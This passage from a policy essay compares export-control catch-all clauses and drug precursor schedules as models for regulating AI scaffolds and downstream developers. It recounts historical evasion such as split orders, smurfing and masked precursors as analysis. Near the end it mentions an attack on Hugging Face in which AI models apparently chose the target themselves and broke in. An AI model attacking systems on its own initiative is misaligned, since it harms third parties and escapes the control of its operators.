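*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three approaches to dealing with downstream developers. Its definition includes anyone who adds a scaffold to another developer's model, so Cedar would qualify without doing any training.

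Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by requiring them to register, test their modified models and report incidents. Officials could then act against a dangerous modification themselves. But there are thousands of these developers, many of them small, and they may know too little about the underlying model to test their modified versions properly.

Another approach is to make the original developer responsible for anticipating modifications. The developer might have to test its model with likely additions, vet customers, watch for misuse or leave a wider safety margin. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what leading developers already do. The approach works poorly for open models, whose developers cannot monitor or withdraw them, and it could encourage companies to forbid useful modifications.

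Governments could also avoid new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness. Tort law can address harms that no legislator foresaw, but only after they happen, and victims may struggle to prove which company was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance for everyone now and requiring original developers, whenever governments regulate them, to consider downstream modifications. They would add duties for some downstream developers later if modified models continue to cause harm. This order is sensible for ordinary products, but waiting for evidence of harm is riskier when the harm could be catastrophic.

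They also sketch who should have those later duties. A downstream developer would be covered only if it modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. One warning sign would be heavy use of compute, perhaps 10% of the threshold that brings original developers under regulation. A covered developer would have to register and show that it had kept the risk acceptable.

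The sketch would cover some companies that the one-third rule misses, such as Birch, the invented company that added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Alder's model. Ten per cent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, and Birch used 20 times that. In California, however, the sketch would exclude Birch at the first step, because Alder's model was below 10²⁶ FLOP and therefore unregulated.

Williams and colleagues chose that first step so that duties on downstream developers would reinforce existing rules without extending them to more models. They accept that a less advanced model could, in theory, become unacceptably dangerous after enough improvement. Their sketch would still not cover someone who assembled a dangerous system entirely from unregulated models, even if that person knew what it could do.

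## Export control catch-all clauses

Export control law covers some people who knowingly assemble dangerous things from unregulated parts. Governments list the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and many add a catch-all clause. This requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the supplier knows, or the government has told it, that the item is meant for a forbidden use, such as making a nuclear weapon. A company may therefore need a licence to export a lathe to a missile factory but not to a car factory. The clauses spread in the early 1990s, after Iraq had equipped several weapons programmes partly with unlisted items.

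### How Iraq bought around the lists

In 1981 Iraq decided to enrich uranium with electromagnets, an old and largely unclassified method. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, suppliers' nuclear control lists did not include the main separation equipment, the relevant machine tools or the software for the calculations. Iraq could buy them without a nuclear export licence, as long as no supplier guessed their purpose and reported it.

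To prevent this, according to exportcontrols.info, Iraq's central procurement office often split a project's shopping list and mixed its items with those from other projects, so that no list looked like one for a weapons project. It also split orders for the parts of a single machine. For 50 prototype centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, Iraq gave drawings of individual components to four companies in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. It had ordered machine tools from some of them and, according to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, asked for the components as samples to check the tools' output. Like the service providers in case 3, each company saw only part of the task, and the buyer combined the results.

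In 1990 an American company was about to ship four industrial furnaces to Iraq, which claimed it needed them to make artificial limbs. The Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts* reports that the four "used together" would have formed a powerful production line for atomic bomb and missile parts. The United States and its allies had dropped export controls on thirty categories of equipment that July, so the White House had to intervene, and by then the company had already crated the furnaces.

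The United Nations (2005) found that Iraq's suppliers knew the final use of what they sold in some cases but not in others. A rule based on knowledge could have covered only the cases in which they knew.

Licensing decisions were a problem as well as gaps in the lists. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* found that the US Commerce Department had approved exports that it knew would end up in Iraq's missile and other military programmes. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the GAO, Congress's audit office, found a wider pattern, counting 1,500 licences for buyers whom the government suspected of involvement in nuclear proliferation. A catch-all clause brings more sales before licensing officials, who can still approve them.

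### The American response

The United States had applied a catch-all to nuclear uses since the early 1980s. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official, explains why the government wanted a broader one. After the Cold War the government removed many items from its lists, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. More than 95% of American exports were not on any list. Licensing them all would have been impractical, but Iraq had shown that some of them could contribute to weapons programmes.

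In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It extended the catch-all to missiles and chemical and biological weapons, put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals, and introduced penalties for citizens who knowingly helped such weapons programmes. When the rules came out the following March, the White House (1991) acknowledged that export controls work best when many countries impose them together.

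### Matrix Churchill and the "package theory"

Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in the English Midlands, was one of the companies that received centrifuge drawings. An Iraqi-controlled company had bought it in 1987. Matrix Churchill's computer-controlled lathes had many civilian uses, and export controls on them were weak. But it also customised machines to make particular components, and according to exportcontrols.info, exporting such a machine for a significant military purpose was illegal without a specific licence.

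In 1991 British Customs charged three of the company's directors over two contracts, one for tools to make shell fuses and one for tools to make rocket-launcher parts. The government had licensed both exports on the understanding that Iraq would use the tools for civil production. HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) describes the prosecution's main argument, the "package theory", that the machine tools, their tooling and their computer programs were, as a whole, specially designed for military purposes. As a fallback, the prosecution argued that the programs and some of the tooling were military by themselves.

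The jury never had to decide whether the package theory, a claim about joint capability, was right. Alan Clark, a former trade minister, accepted under cross-examination that manufacturers might have inferred from a meeting with him that they need not state the true use of their machines. He had been "economical with the actualité", in the words quoted in Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report*. The prosecution dropped the case, and the judge directed the jury to acquit.

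One of the defendants had also been passing information to British intelligence. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* adds that junior ministers had quietly relaxed the rules on exports to Iraq without telling Customs. The case exposed a weakness in prosecutions that depend on the seller's knowledge, because the defence can also ask what the government knew. Officials who license a sale while aware of its real purpose will struggle to punish the seller for concealing it.

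### An unlisted item and a forbidden use

The American catch-alls are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Section 744.2 covers nuclear uses, 744.3 covers missiles and 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons. All three apply to goods, software and technology "subject to" the regulations. That category includes most items of American origin and some made abroad, but generally not openly published software.

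The restricted uses are broad. Under section 744.2 (eCFR, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item will be used "directly or indirectly" in nuclear explosive activities, which include research on a component of a nuclear device. Exports to some countries are exempt. Section 744.4 applies to chemical and biological weapons in any country.

Article 4 of the dual-use regulation adopted by the European Union (2021) applies to items intended, "in their entirety or in part", for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that can carry them, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military equipment. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rule by pointing out that a weapon needs other components too.

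None of these clauses depends on what the item can do alone. The code interpreter in the opening section scored 0% on the dangerous task, but an exporter who knew that a buyer wanted it for a biological weapon would still need a licence. Officials consider the item's importance when they decide whether to grant the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires them to refuse if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon. California's SB 53 uses a similar phrase, but a court applies it after the harm, whereas export officials decide before the item leaves, with advice from other departments and sometimes from intelligence agencies.

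### What counts as knowledge

A supplier does not have to be certain of the buyer's purpose, because the US definition of knowledge, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quotes it, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a supplier consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, notes that the United States uses the same standard against companies that pay bribes through agents. In 2004 BIS proposed a standard based on what a reasonable person would have known, which would have covered more suppliers who were careless, but the definition still refers to a high probability.

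*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains how a company should apply the standard. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or a buyer offering cash for something very expensive. A company that notices one must enquire. If the answers do not explain it, the company should abandon the sale or take the matter to BIS. Without a red flag, the company can generally rely on what the customer says. It must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product.

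Several red flags concern combinations. One is a request to service equipment that a third party altered after export for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. Another is a bridge or tunnel between an ordinary chip factory and an advanced one. BIS treats the two buildings as a single facility unless it has advised otherwise.

A third concerns processors that manufacturers assemble from several smaller chips, called chiplets. A chip factory should look more closely at an order from a company based in China, or in certain other countries, if the finished processor will have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A factory that knows several chiplets will share a package must count the transistors in all those it makes, but not in those made elsewhere. Suppose a processor contains two chiplets with 30 billion transistors each. A factory that makes both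 counts 60 billion and must investigate, but if two factories make one each, neither has to because each counts only 30 billion.

The knowledge standard also works poorly for products with many buyers. Suppose a company sells a scaffold to 100,000 customers, and one customer in 10,000 wants it for a weapons programme. The chance that at least one sale goes to such a customer is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

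The company can be almost certain that it is supplying a weapons programme. But the probability for any particular sale is 0.01%, and the clause applies to each export separately. The company can therefore supply all the buyers unless one of them raises a red flag.

### Government notices

Officials can fill some of these gaps by telling suppliers about risks they don't know of. Under section 744.2, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that it will contribute to a nuclear weapon. This is a lower standard than knowledge of a high probability, and the government can base its decision on secret intelligence. BIS may give the notice orally at first but must confirm it in writing within two working days. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter must stop the shipment until it has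 a licence.

Companies wanted this system. Nilsson recalls exporters complaining that they did not know which buyers and uses worried the government. The government can also use notices to warn suppliers about purchases that no single supplier could connect. If intelligence officers had recognised Iraq's centrifuge project, for example, they could have warned all four companies without showing any of them the others' drawings.

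In the EU, as in the United States, a supplier needs a licence if the authorities have informed it that an item may be meant for a forbidden use. Unlike in the United States, a supplier that discovers such a use itself must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Article 4(3) lets each member state go further and require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion. Because these national rules differ, the European Commission's *Information Note* (2022) lists them for exporters.

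| What has happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier knows of a forbidden use | It needs a licence | It must notify the authorities, who decide |
| The supplier only has suspicions | It must resolve any red flags first | It needs a licence if national law says so |
| The government has sent a notice | It needs a licence | It needs a licence |

### Controls on people

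Section 744.6 applies to what a person does, so it can cover help that involves no controlled item. A "U.S. person" may not "support" the covered weapons programmes without a licence. The term includes American citizens, permanent residents, companies and anyone in the country. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, support includes shipping a foreign-made item between two other countries, arranging the shipment, or performing any service.

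The test for services is easier to meet than the test for goods. A service provider need only know that the service *may* assist the weapons programme, whereas an exporter of goods must know that the item *will* be used in it. An engineer who connects an uncontrolled model to uncontrolled laboratory software for a foreign weapons programme would therefore probably need a licence. The EU has no equally broad rule. According to Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force*, its controls on technical assistance concern items already on its list.

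The United States has gradually extended section 744.6. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added support for foreign military intelligence to the activities the section covers. In October 2022, BIS used its power to issue notices to restrict American help for advanced chip factories in China, on the ground that such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the section to help for foreign militaries and intelligence services generally, but the August 2026 text does not include this.

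### Two cases in which the clause worked

In 2003 a German company, Optronic, tried to send 22 tonnes of strong aluminium tubes to North Korea, naming a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the buyer. The tubes were suitable for centrifuge casings. German officials had already told the company that the export needed a licence, but it loaded the tubes onto a French ship anyway. The authorities had the ship intercepted in Egypt, and a German court later sent Optronic's owner to prison. Because of the warning, he couldn't claim that he had sold ordinary tubes in good faith, but the government still had to find the ship to stop the export.

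The other case concerned a completed sale. In 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid a fine of $8.5 million. It was charged with having reason to believe the laboratory would use the computers, directly or indirectly, in work on nuclear explosives. Prosecutors did not have to show that the computers could design a weapon by themselves. The buyer's identity made the purpose fairly obvious, which is seldom true of a front company or a reseller.

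It is hard to tell how many dangerous sales catch-alls prevent. A count of refused licences would include refusals of harmless exports, and would miss buyers who gave up and companies that declined an order after noticing a red flag. Some evidence suggests that use of catch-alls varies widely. *Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation* (Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder, 2022) describes EU states' powers over unlisted exports to embargoed countries as long-standing but rarely used.

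### The Khan network and countries without controls

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who helped Pakistan build its nuclear weapons, later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. For Libya, his associates ordered parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, the company made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

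American and British intelligence had been watching the network. In October 2003 the German owner of a ship called the *BBC China* agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear programme.

Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010, so a Malaysian catch-all did not contribute to the seizure. The network had deliberately placed the work in a country with weak controls. Even with a catch-all, the company might not have had the required knowledge, since a non-expert could easily mistake the centrifuge parts for something else. A government notice would have given the company that knowledge, but it would also have alerted the network that it was being watched.

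Stewart concludes in *International nuclear trade controls* that the reforms after Iraq were too limited to deal with the wider risks of nuclear trade, partly because governments preferred ad hoc and voluntary measures. The control lists still had gaps. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that nuclear export controls still did not cover computer-controlled machine tools that Iraq's atomic energy commission had sought in 2001 and 2002.

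### Western electronics in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, researchers from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems. They found at least 450 foreign-made components, most of them American. Only about 80 were of types subject to US export controls. The rest were mainly ordinary electronics that manufacturers sell in very large quantities through distributors.

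A catch-all clause depends on what the exporter knows about the end use, and selling through distributors can keep the exporter from knowing it. Suppose a chipmaker sells to a distributor in Germany, which sells to a trader in Turkey, which sells to a company in Hong Kong, which ships the chips to Russia. The Hong Kong company may know that the chips are going into missiles, but it is outside the jurisdiction of German courts and has little reason to tell anyone. The chipmaker has a truthful statement from its own customer and no red flag to investigate.

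The United States now requires a licence for any item subject to its regulations if the item is intended for military use in Russia. The corresponding rule for China covers only listed items. But a rule that covers more items does not help a supplier who doesn't know how they will be used, so governments returned to lists. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up the Common High Priority List, which had grown to 50 customs codes by 2024. It includes processors, memory chips and other parts that investigators had repeatedly found in Russian weapons. Customs officers can check these codes without asking about anyone's intentions.

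The list did not stop the trade either. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported $8.77 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Companies based in countries that had imposed sanctions accounted for about 44% of this, although much of their production took place elsewhere. The fall in import value may understate the sanctions' effect, because Russian buyers were paying more for each part. Still, the small decline suggests that the main obstacle was resale through third countries, which neither the list nor the catch-all could easily control.

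Governments then turned to banks, which may see payments that a manufacturer does not. Section 744.6 lists financing as a form of support. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) advised banks to weigh heavily whether a customer is on a restricted list. *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (2024) explains that banks should closely review transactions since 2023 that involved high-priority items and Russia. Cloud providers may be in a similar position in AI, because one provider's computers can run models, tools and scaffolds from many suppliers.

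### Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay below US performance limits. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the company's best chips, but it has fast memory and fast connections to other chips. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that someone would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer.

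A supercomputer is an example of joint capability that export law already defines. Under the American rules, it is a system with a collective capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H20 performs about 4.4 × 10¹³ single-precision operations per second, so the number needed is

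(2 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (4.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 4,500.

An H20 could therefore be below the limit for a single chip and still be useful in a controlled system. The notice let officials act on this risk without waiting for a new rule. However, it worked much like a private list, since it restricted sales by the chip's properties, whether or not Nvidia knew of any supercomputer.

What happened next had little to do with supercomputers. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return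 for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions that included independent testing and volume limits.

The government never explained publicly why a risk that justified stopping H20 exports in April had become acceptable by August. Officials can issue notices quickly because they don't have to publish their evidence or consult anyone. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials are managing a danger or bargaining over trade.

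### From chips to the models they train

In May 2025 the Commerce Department explained how its existing catch-alls could apply to AI training. A company may need a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, for a customer based in China or another embargoed country. The same applies if the cloud provider changes how it uses the chips after delivery. An American who knowingly helps with the training may need a licence too. Accompanying guidance listed red flags, such as a data centre that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

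This policy applies to a forbidden purpose at every stage, from the chip to the cloud service to the finished model, even though each supplier handles only one stage. It suits a model trained specifically to design missiles. It is much less useful for a general-purpose model, because the customer may not decide to use it for weapons until after training, so the chip exporter could not have known about the plan at the time of export.

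The BIS list of red flags also covers AI models themselves. Under this red flag, cloud providers that help foreign customers train certain controlled models should ask whether the customer plans to export the weights. BIS wrote it for the January 2025 rule on model weights, which the Trump administration said it was withdrawing, so the red flag's practical force is unclear.

### Catch-alls for models and scaffolds

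Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2023 for applying catch-alls to AI. They pointed out that it was already illegal to export an American model knowing that someone would use it to develop a missile or a biological weapon. If the supplier did not know, BIS could send a notice. Neither power requires legislators to choose a compute threshold or predict which components will be dangerous together.

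Weinstein and Wolf place particular weight on section 744.6 because it can apply even when the software is open-source, foreign or too widely available to control. An American who uses a freely downloadable model to help a foreign weapons programme is still supporting that programme. They argue that the rule avoids a free-speech problem under the US Constitution because it restricts a person's activity and leaves everyone free to publish the software.

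Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, is more cautious. Writing in 2026, he agrees that catch-alls already cover models and training data destined for weapons of mass destruction, but he doubts that governments can easily enforce them. Models usually cross borders as files, so customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect, and investigators may need digital forensics to prove that anyone sent them. Some researchers and companies may not realise that they are exporters. Countries interpret the rules differently, and no treaty specifies which military uses of AI are unacceptable. Brockmann recommends that governments state more clearly which uses should trigger controls and extend military end-use rules to more high-risk buyers.

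These positions are compatible, because Weinstein and Wolf mainly describe what the law permits and Brockmann what officials can detect. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. That objection is strongest against lists meant to stop software from spreading. Even when a model is available everywhere, a catch-all can still be used to punish those who knowingly supply it, or their own expertise, to a weapons programme.

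Detection may also be easier for some AI services than it was for machine tools. Matrix Churchill could not watch its lathes at work in Iraq, but a company that hosts a model can often see what a customer asks it to do. If someone's requests move from general chemistry to the production of a nerve agent, the provider has a red flag. Under the rule against self-blinding, a provider that deleted its records specifically to avoid learning about misuse could be liable. But many customers have good reasons for wanting their records deleted, so a regulator would have to determine why a provider deleted them.

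It is unclear whether giving a customer abroad access to a hosted model counts as an export under EU law. The EU's definition includes making software available electronically to someone abroad, but a customer who sends questions to a model and receives answers may not have received the software. The American rule on services would more clearly cover a provider that knew its model's answers might assist a weapons programme.

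A larger gap is that the present lists of forbidden uses cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and various military purposes, but not cyberattacks in general, where large gains from combining components are more plausible than in biology. If a criminal group wanted two models and a scaffold to attack a hospital, a supplier who knew this might break other laws by providing them, but the weapons catch-alls would not require a licence. Legislators could add serious cyberattacks to the list without changing the rest of the clause, but they would also have to extend it to domestic sales, since Weinstein and Wolf note that export controls do not reach activities that take place entirely within the United States and involve no foreign persons.

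Even that wider clause would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models chose the target themselves. A catch-all applies when a person knows about a forbidden use or when officials see the risk early enough to send a notice, and neither happened before the models broke in.

The clause is also weak against the publisher in case 4, who has no customer to ask about red flags and could not recall the scaffold after a notice. Section 744.6 could still apply to an American who later connects the scaffold to an open-weight model for a foreign weapons programme, but the publisher would probably have no duty unless they knew about that person.

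## Drug precursor schedules

A schedule is a legal list of named items, each carrying fixed duties that apply whether or not anyone suspects a crime. A catch-all clause, by contrast, depends on what the supplier knows. Both the chemical weapons treaty and drug law have schedules. Drug law lists precursors, which are substances with lawful uses that are also inputs to a prohibited product. Pseudoephedrine, for example, relieves a blocked nose but is also an ingredient of illegal methamphetamine. Few governments want to ban a cold medicine, so most control who sells it and how much each customer can buy.

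A schedule restricts a dangerous combination by controlling one of its ingredients. Suppose chemists can make a drug from A and B or from A and C. Listing A covers both recipes, but listing only B leaves the second recipe uncontrolled. A schedule works if every dangerous combination contains at least one listed ingredient, and it fails once someone finds a combination that contains none. Regulators can list A without showing that it is dangerous by itself, as long as they know the recipes.

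### Two tables and two lists

The main treaty is the 1988 UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, which 191 states had joined by November 2024. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) monitors how states apply it. According to INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025), the Convention's two tables cover 51 chemicals. Roughly, Table I contains ingredients that become part of a drug, and Table II contains solvents and other processing chemicals.

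Governments must monitor trade in the chemicals listed in both tables and seize shipments if they have good reason to think they are meant for illegal drugs. An importing country can also ask exporting countries to notify it before a Table I chemical leaves, which gives its officials time to check the buyer and object. By late 2024, 122 governments had made this request, and many had extended it to Table II.

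The United States has its own List I and List II. Companies that distribute, import or export List I chemicals must generally register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but those that handle only List II chemicals don't have to. For both lists, sellers must identify their customers, keep records for two years and usually give 15 days' notice of imports and exports. Under guidance from the DEA (2025), they must also report any order for an extraordinary quantity and any transaction with a person the agency has warned them about.

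Many of these duties begin at a threshold quantity, and a seller must add up what each customer buys in a calendar month. If the threshold were 1 kilogram, five sales of 300 grams to one customer in a month would count as 1.5 kilograms and trigger the duties. But each seller counts only its own sales, so a customer who bought 300 grams from each of five sellers would stay below the threshold at all of them.

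The Convention also covers equipment, and traffickers have found a gap there. Some governments told INCB that importers were bringing in tablet-making machines as separate parts and assembling them locally.

### The shutdown of two suppliers in 1995

Methamphetamine provides the best evidence on schedules because researchers have measured what happened after several controls. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors used to make the drug in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the consequences in *The War on Drugs*.

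They compared monthly figures from before and after the shutdown, mostly for California. Their data included the price and purity of drugs that agents had bought or seized, admissions to hospitals and treatment centres, drug tests of people under arrest, and police records. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in drug use probably does not explain the fall in methamphetamine admissions.

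| Outcome | Change after the shutdown | Time to return to about its earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | 18 months |

The share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine also fell, by 55%. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial reduction in property or violent crime. Higher prices may have led some users to steal more while others used less, or the drug may cause less crime than officials had assumed.

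These effects were very large for a drug policy, but brief. In *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, Pollack attributes the recovery to the many ways suppliers can adapt, including new manufacturing processes.

### Four federal controls

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu examined four federal controls on methamphetamine precursors, introduced between 1989 and 1997. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray include Cunningham and Liu's results in their 2025 review of 26 studies, *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* The table shows the estimates for California.

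| Year | What the control added | Hospital admissions | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk | Fell by 35% | Fell by 44% |
| 1995 | Products with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Fell by 48% | Fell by 51% |
| 1996 | Products that combine ephedrine with other drugs | No effect | No effect |
| 1997 | Products containing pseudoephedrine | Fell by 53% | Fell by 60% |

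Producers moved from one legal form of the ingredient to another, and regulators followed. Purity started to recover within three years of the 1989 control and passed 80% of its earlier level within five. The 1996 control probably failed because large producers were not using the products it covered.

The 1989 law is a useful check because it also controlled chemicals used to make heroin and cocaine. Arrests for both drugs fell, but arrests for marijuana, which requires no listed chemical, did not. Heroin's price rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%, and these effects lasted two to five years.

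The 1995 result is harder to interpret because the new rule took effect in August, three months after the DEA had shut down the two suppliers. Cunningham and Liu attribute the fall in admissions to the rule, and Dobkin and Nicosia attribute it to the shutdown. Giommoni and colleagues count both interventions as effective, but the two studies were probably measuring much the same fall. If the shutdown caused most of it, the episode is better evidence for enforcement against a few large suppliers than for adding another product to a list. The two are related, however, because the DEA can shut down a chemical supplier only if the law already places duties on it.

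### Retail limits and pooled buying

Wholesale controls did little to stop small producers, who bought cold medicine from pharmacies. Congress addressed them in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in stages during 2006. The act limited each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Pharmacies had to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check each buyer's identity and record the sale.

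The 30-day limit is an aggregation rule, since it adds up purchases that would each be lawful alone. At first many pharmacies kept separate logbooks, so a person could reach the limit at one and start again at the next. Some states then connected the pharmacies, including Tennessee, which passed a law in 2011 to introduce a shared electronic log that tracks sales in real time, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Comptroller releases report on methamphetamine production in Tennessee* (2013). A pharmacist there can see what a customer has bought elsewhere before agreeing to a sale.

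Groups of buyers could still defeat the shared log. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine* describes "smurfing", in which an organiser recruits people to buy up to the legal limit at several shops and then pools their purchases. If twenty people each buy 9 grams a month, the organiser receives 180 grams, but the log shows twenty customers within the law because it adds up purchases by person rather than by group. Bank customers have used similar methods to avoid reports of large cash deposits. An AI company that limits each account would have the same difficulty with someone who controlled twenty accounts.

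GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) compared electronic tracking of pseudoephedrine sales with a stricter policy in Oregon and Mississippi, which required a prescription. It counted "lab incidents", meaning seizures of laboratories, dumpsites, chemicals and glassware. Nationally, these fell until 2007, then rose as people found new ways to obtain pseudoephedrine and make methamphetamine. Tracking helped pharmacies enforce sales limits but did not reduce lab incidents, while requiring a prescription appeared to reduce them.

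A prescription requirement makes pooling harder because each recruit has to persuade a doctor as well as a pharmacist. Most of the evidence comes from Mississippi, where separate studies estimate that laboratory seizures fell by 50% to 77% after the requirement began in 2010. In Oregon, which introduced its requirement in 2006, seizures were already so low that researchers could find no further effect. Even in Mississippi, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no change in the price of methamphetamine, and suggest that production may have moved to other states. Both states dropped the requirement in 2022.

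### Production moves to Mexico

Closing small methamphetamine laboratories was worthwhile in itself, because they caused fires and contaminated homes, but it did not make the drug scarce. One study in the review by Giommoni and colleagues estimates that state restrictions on pseudoephedrine reduced laboratory seizures by 36%, with no detectable change in arrests, consumption or price.

In another study, Freylejer and Orr explain why. The restrictions raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%, but buyers turned to Mexican supplies. Imports rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away. Freylejer and Orr found that prices still rose by 30% to 55%, depending on the area, but imports prevented 62% to 83% of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

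Similar shifts happened elsewhere. When Canada tightened its controls in 2003, methamphetamine in the United States became purer, probably because Mexican producers replaced the lost supply. Controls in the Czech Republic had no measurable effect on arrests or poisonings, and researchers there think organised groups obtained the ingredients from neighbouring countries.

Mexico then restricted the precursors itself. Its most effective action was again against a single supplier, a pharmaceutical company it closed in 2007. Methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and by 48% in Texas, and the share of Americans who reported using the drug in the past month fell by 45%. Mexico banned pseudoephedrine the following year, but the ban had no measurable effect in the United States. Large producers were turning to ingredients that did not come from cold medicine.

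Thirty-five years of precursor controls have repeatedly interrupted the methamphetamine trade without ending it. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) still describes production in North America as highly efficient and industrial in scale.

### Fentanyl and the delay before listing

Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, is harder to control by listing precursors because its makers have more ingredients to choose from. China Daily reports that the precursors have changed constantly and that many have easy substitutes.

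The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs has added fentanyl precursors to Table I in three rounds. The first two precursors came under control in October 2017. Producers turned to less direct ingredients, and the Commission added three more in November 2022. In 2023 American officials seized 2.5 tonnes of another chemical on its way to Mexico, enough to make 1.2 to 2.8 tonnes of fentanyl. That chemical and one other came under control in December 2024.

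This last round shows how slow the process is. The Commission voted on 19 March 2024, but its decision took effect on 3 December, 259 days later. Governments get 180 days to prepare after formal notice, and the notice itself takes time. Even if officials had first noticed the chemical on the last day of 2023, traffickers would have had 11 months without international control, which is often longer than they need to switch to another ingredient.

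In 2023 the United States reported a seizure of 6 kilograms of another substitute, a "masked" precursor, which producers design to look different from a listed chemical but can easily convert back into it. Health Canada reports that the number and variety of precursors in the samples its laboratories receive have grown rapidly since 2020.

In the year to November 2024, governments used an INCB reporting system to share details of more than 500 incidents involving precursors and equipment. The incidents involved 147 chemicals, only 18 of which were under international control.

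Listing a chemical does not remove it from illegal trade. One fentanyl precursor listed in 2017 was still the most commonly seized of the controlled fentanyl precursors in 2023, when more than 580 kilograms were seized. Lawful international trade in that chemical was 2 grams in the latest year on record. Listing at least makes illegal trade easy to recognize, since almost any large shipment is suspicious, but officials still have to find the shipments.

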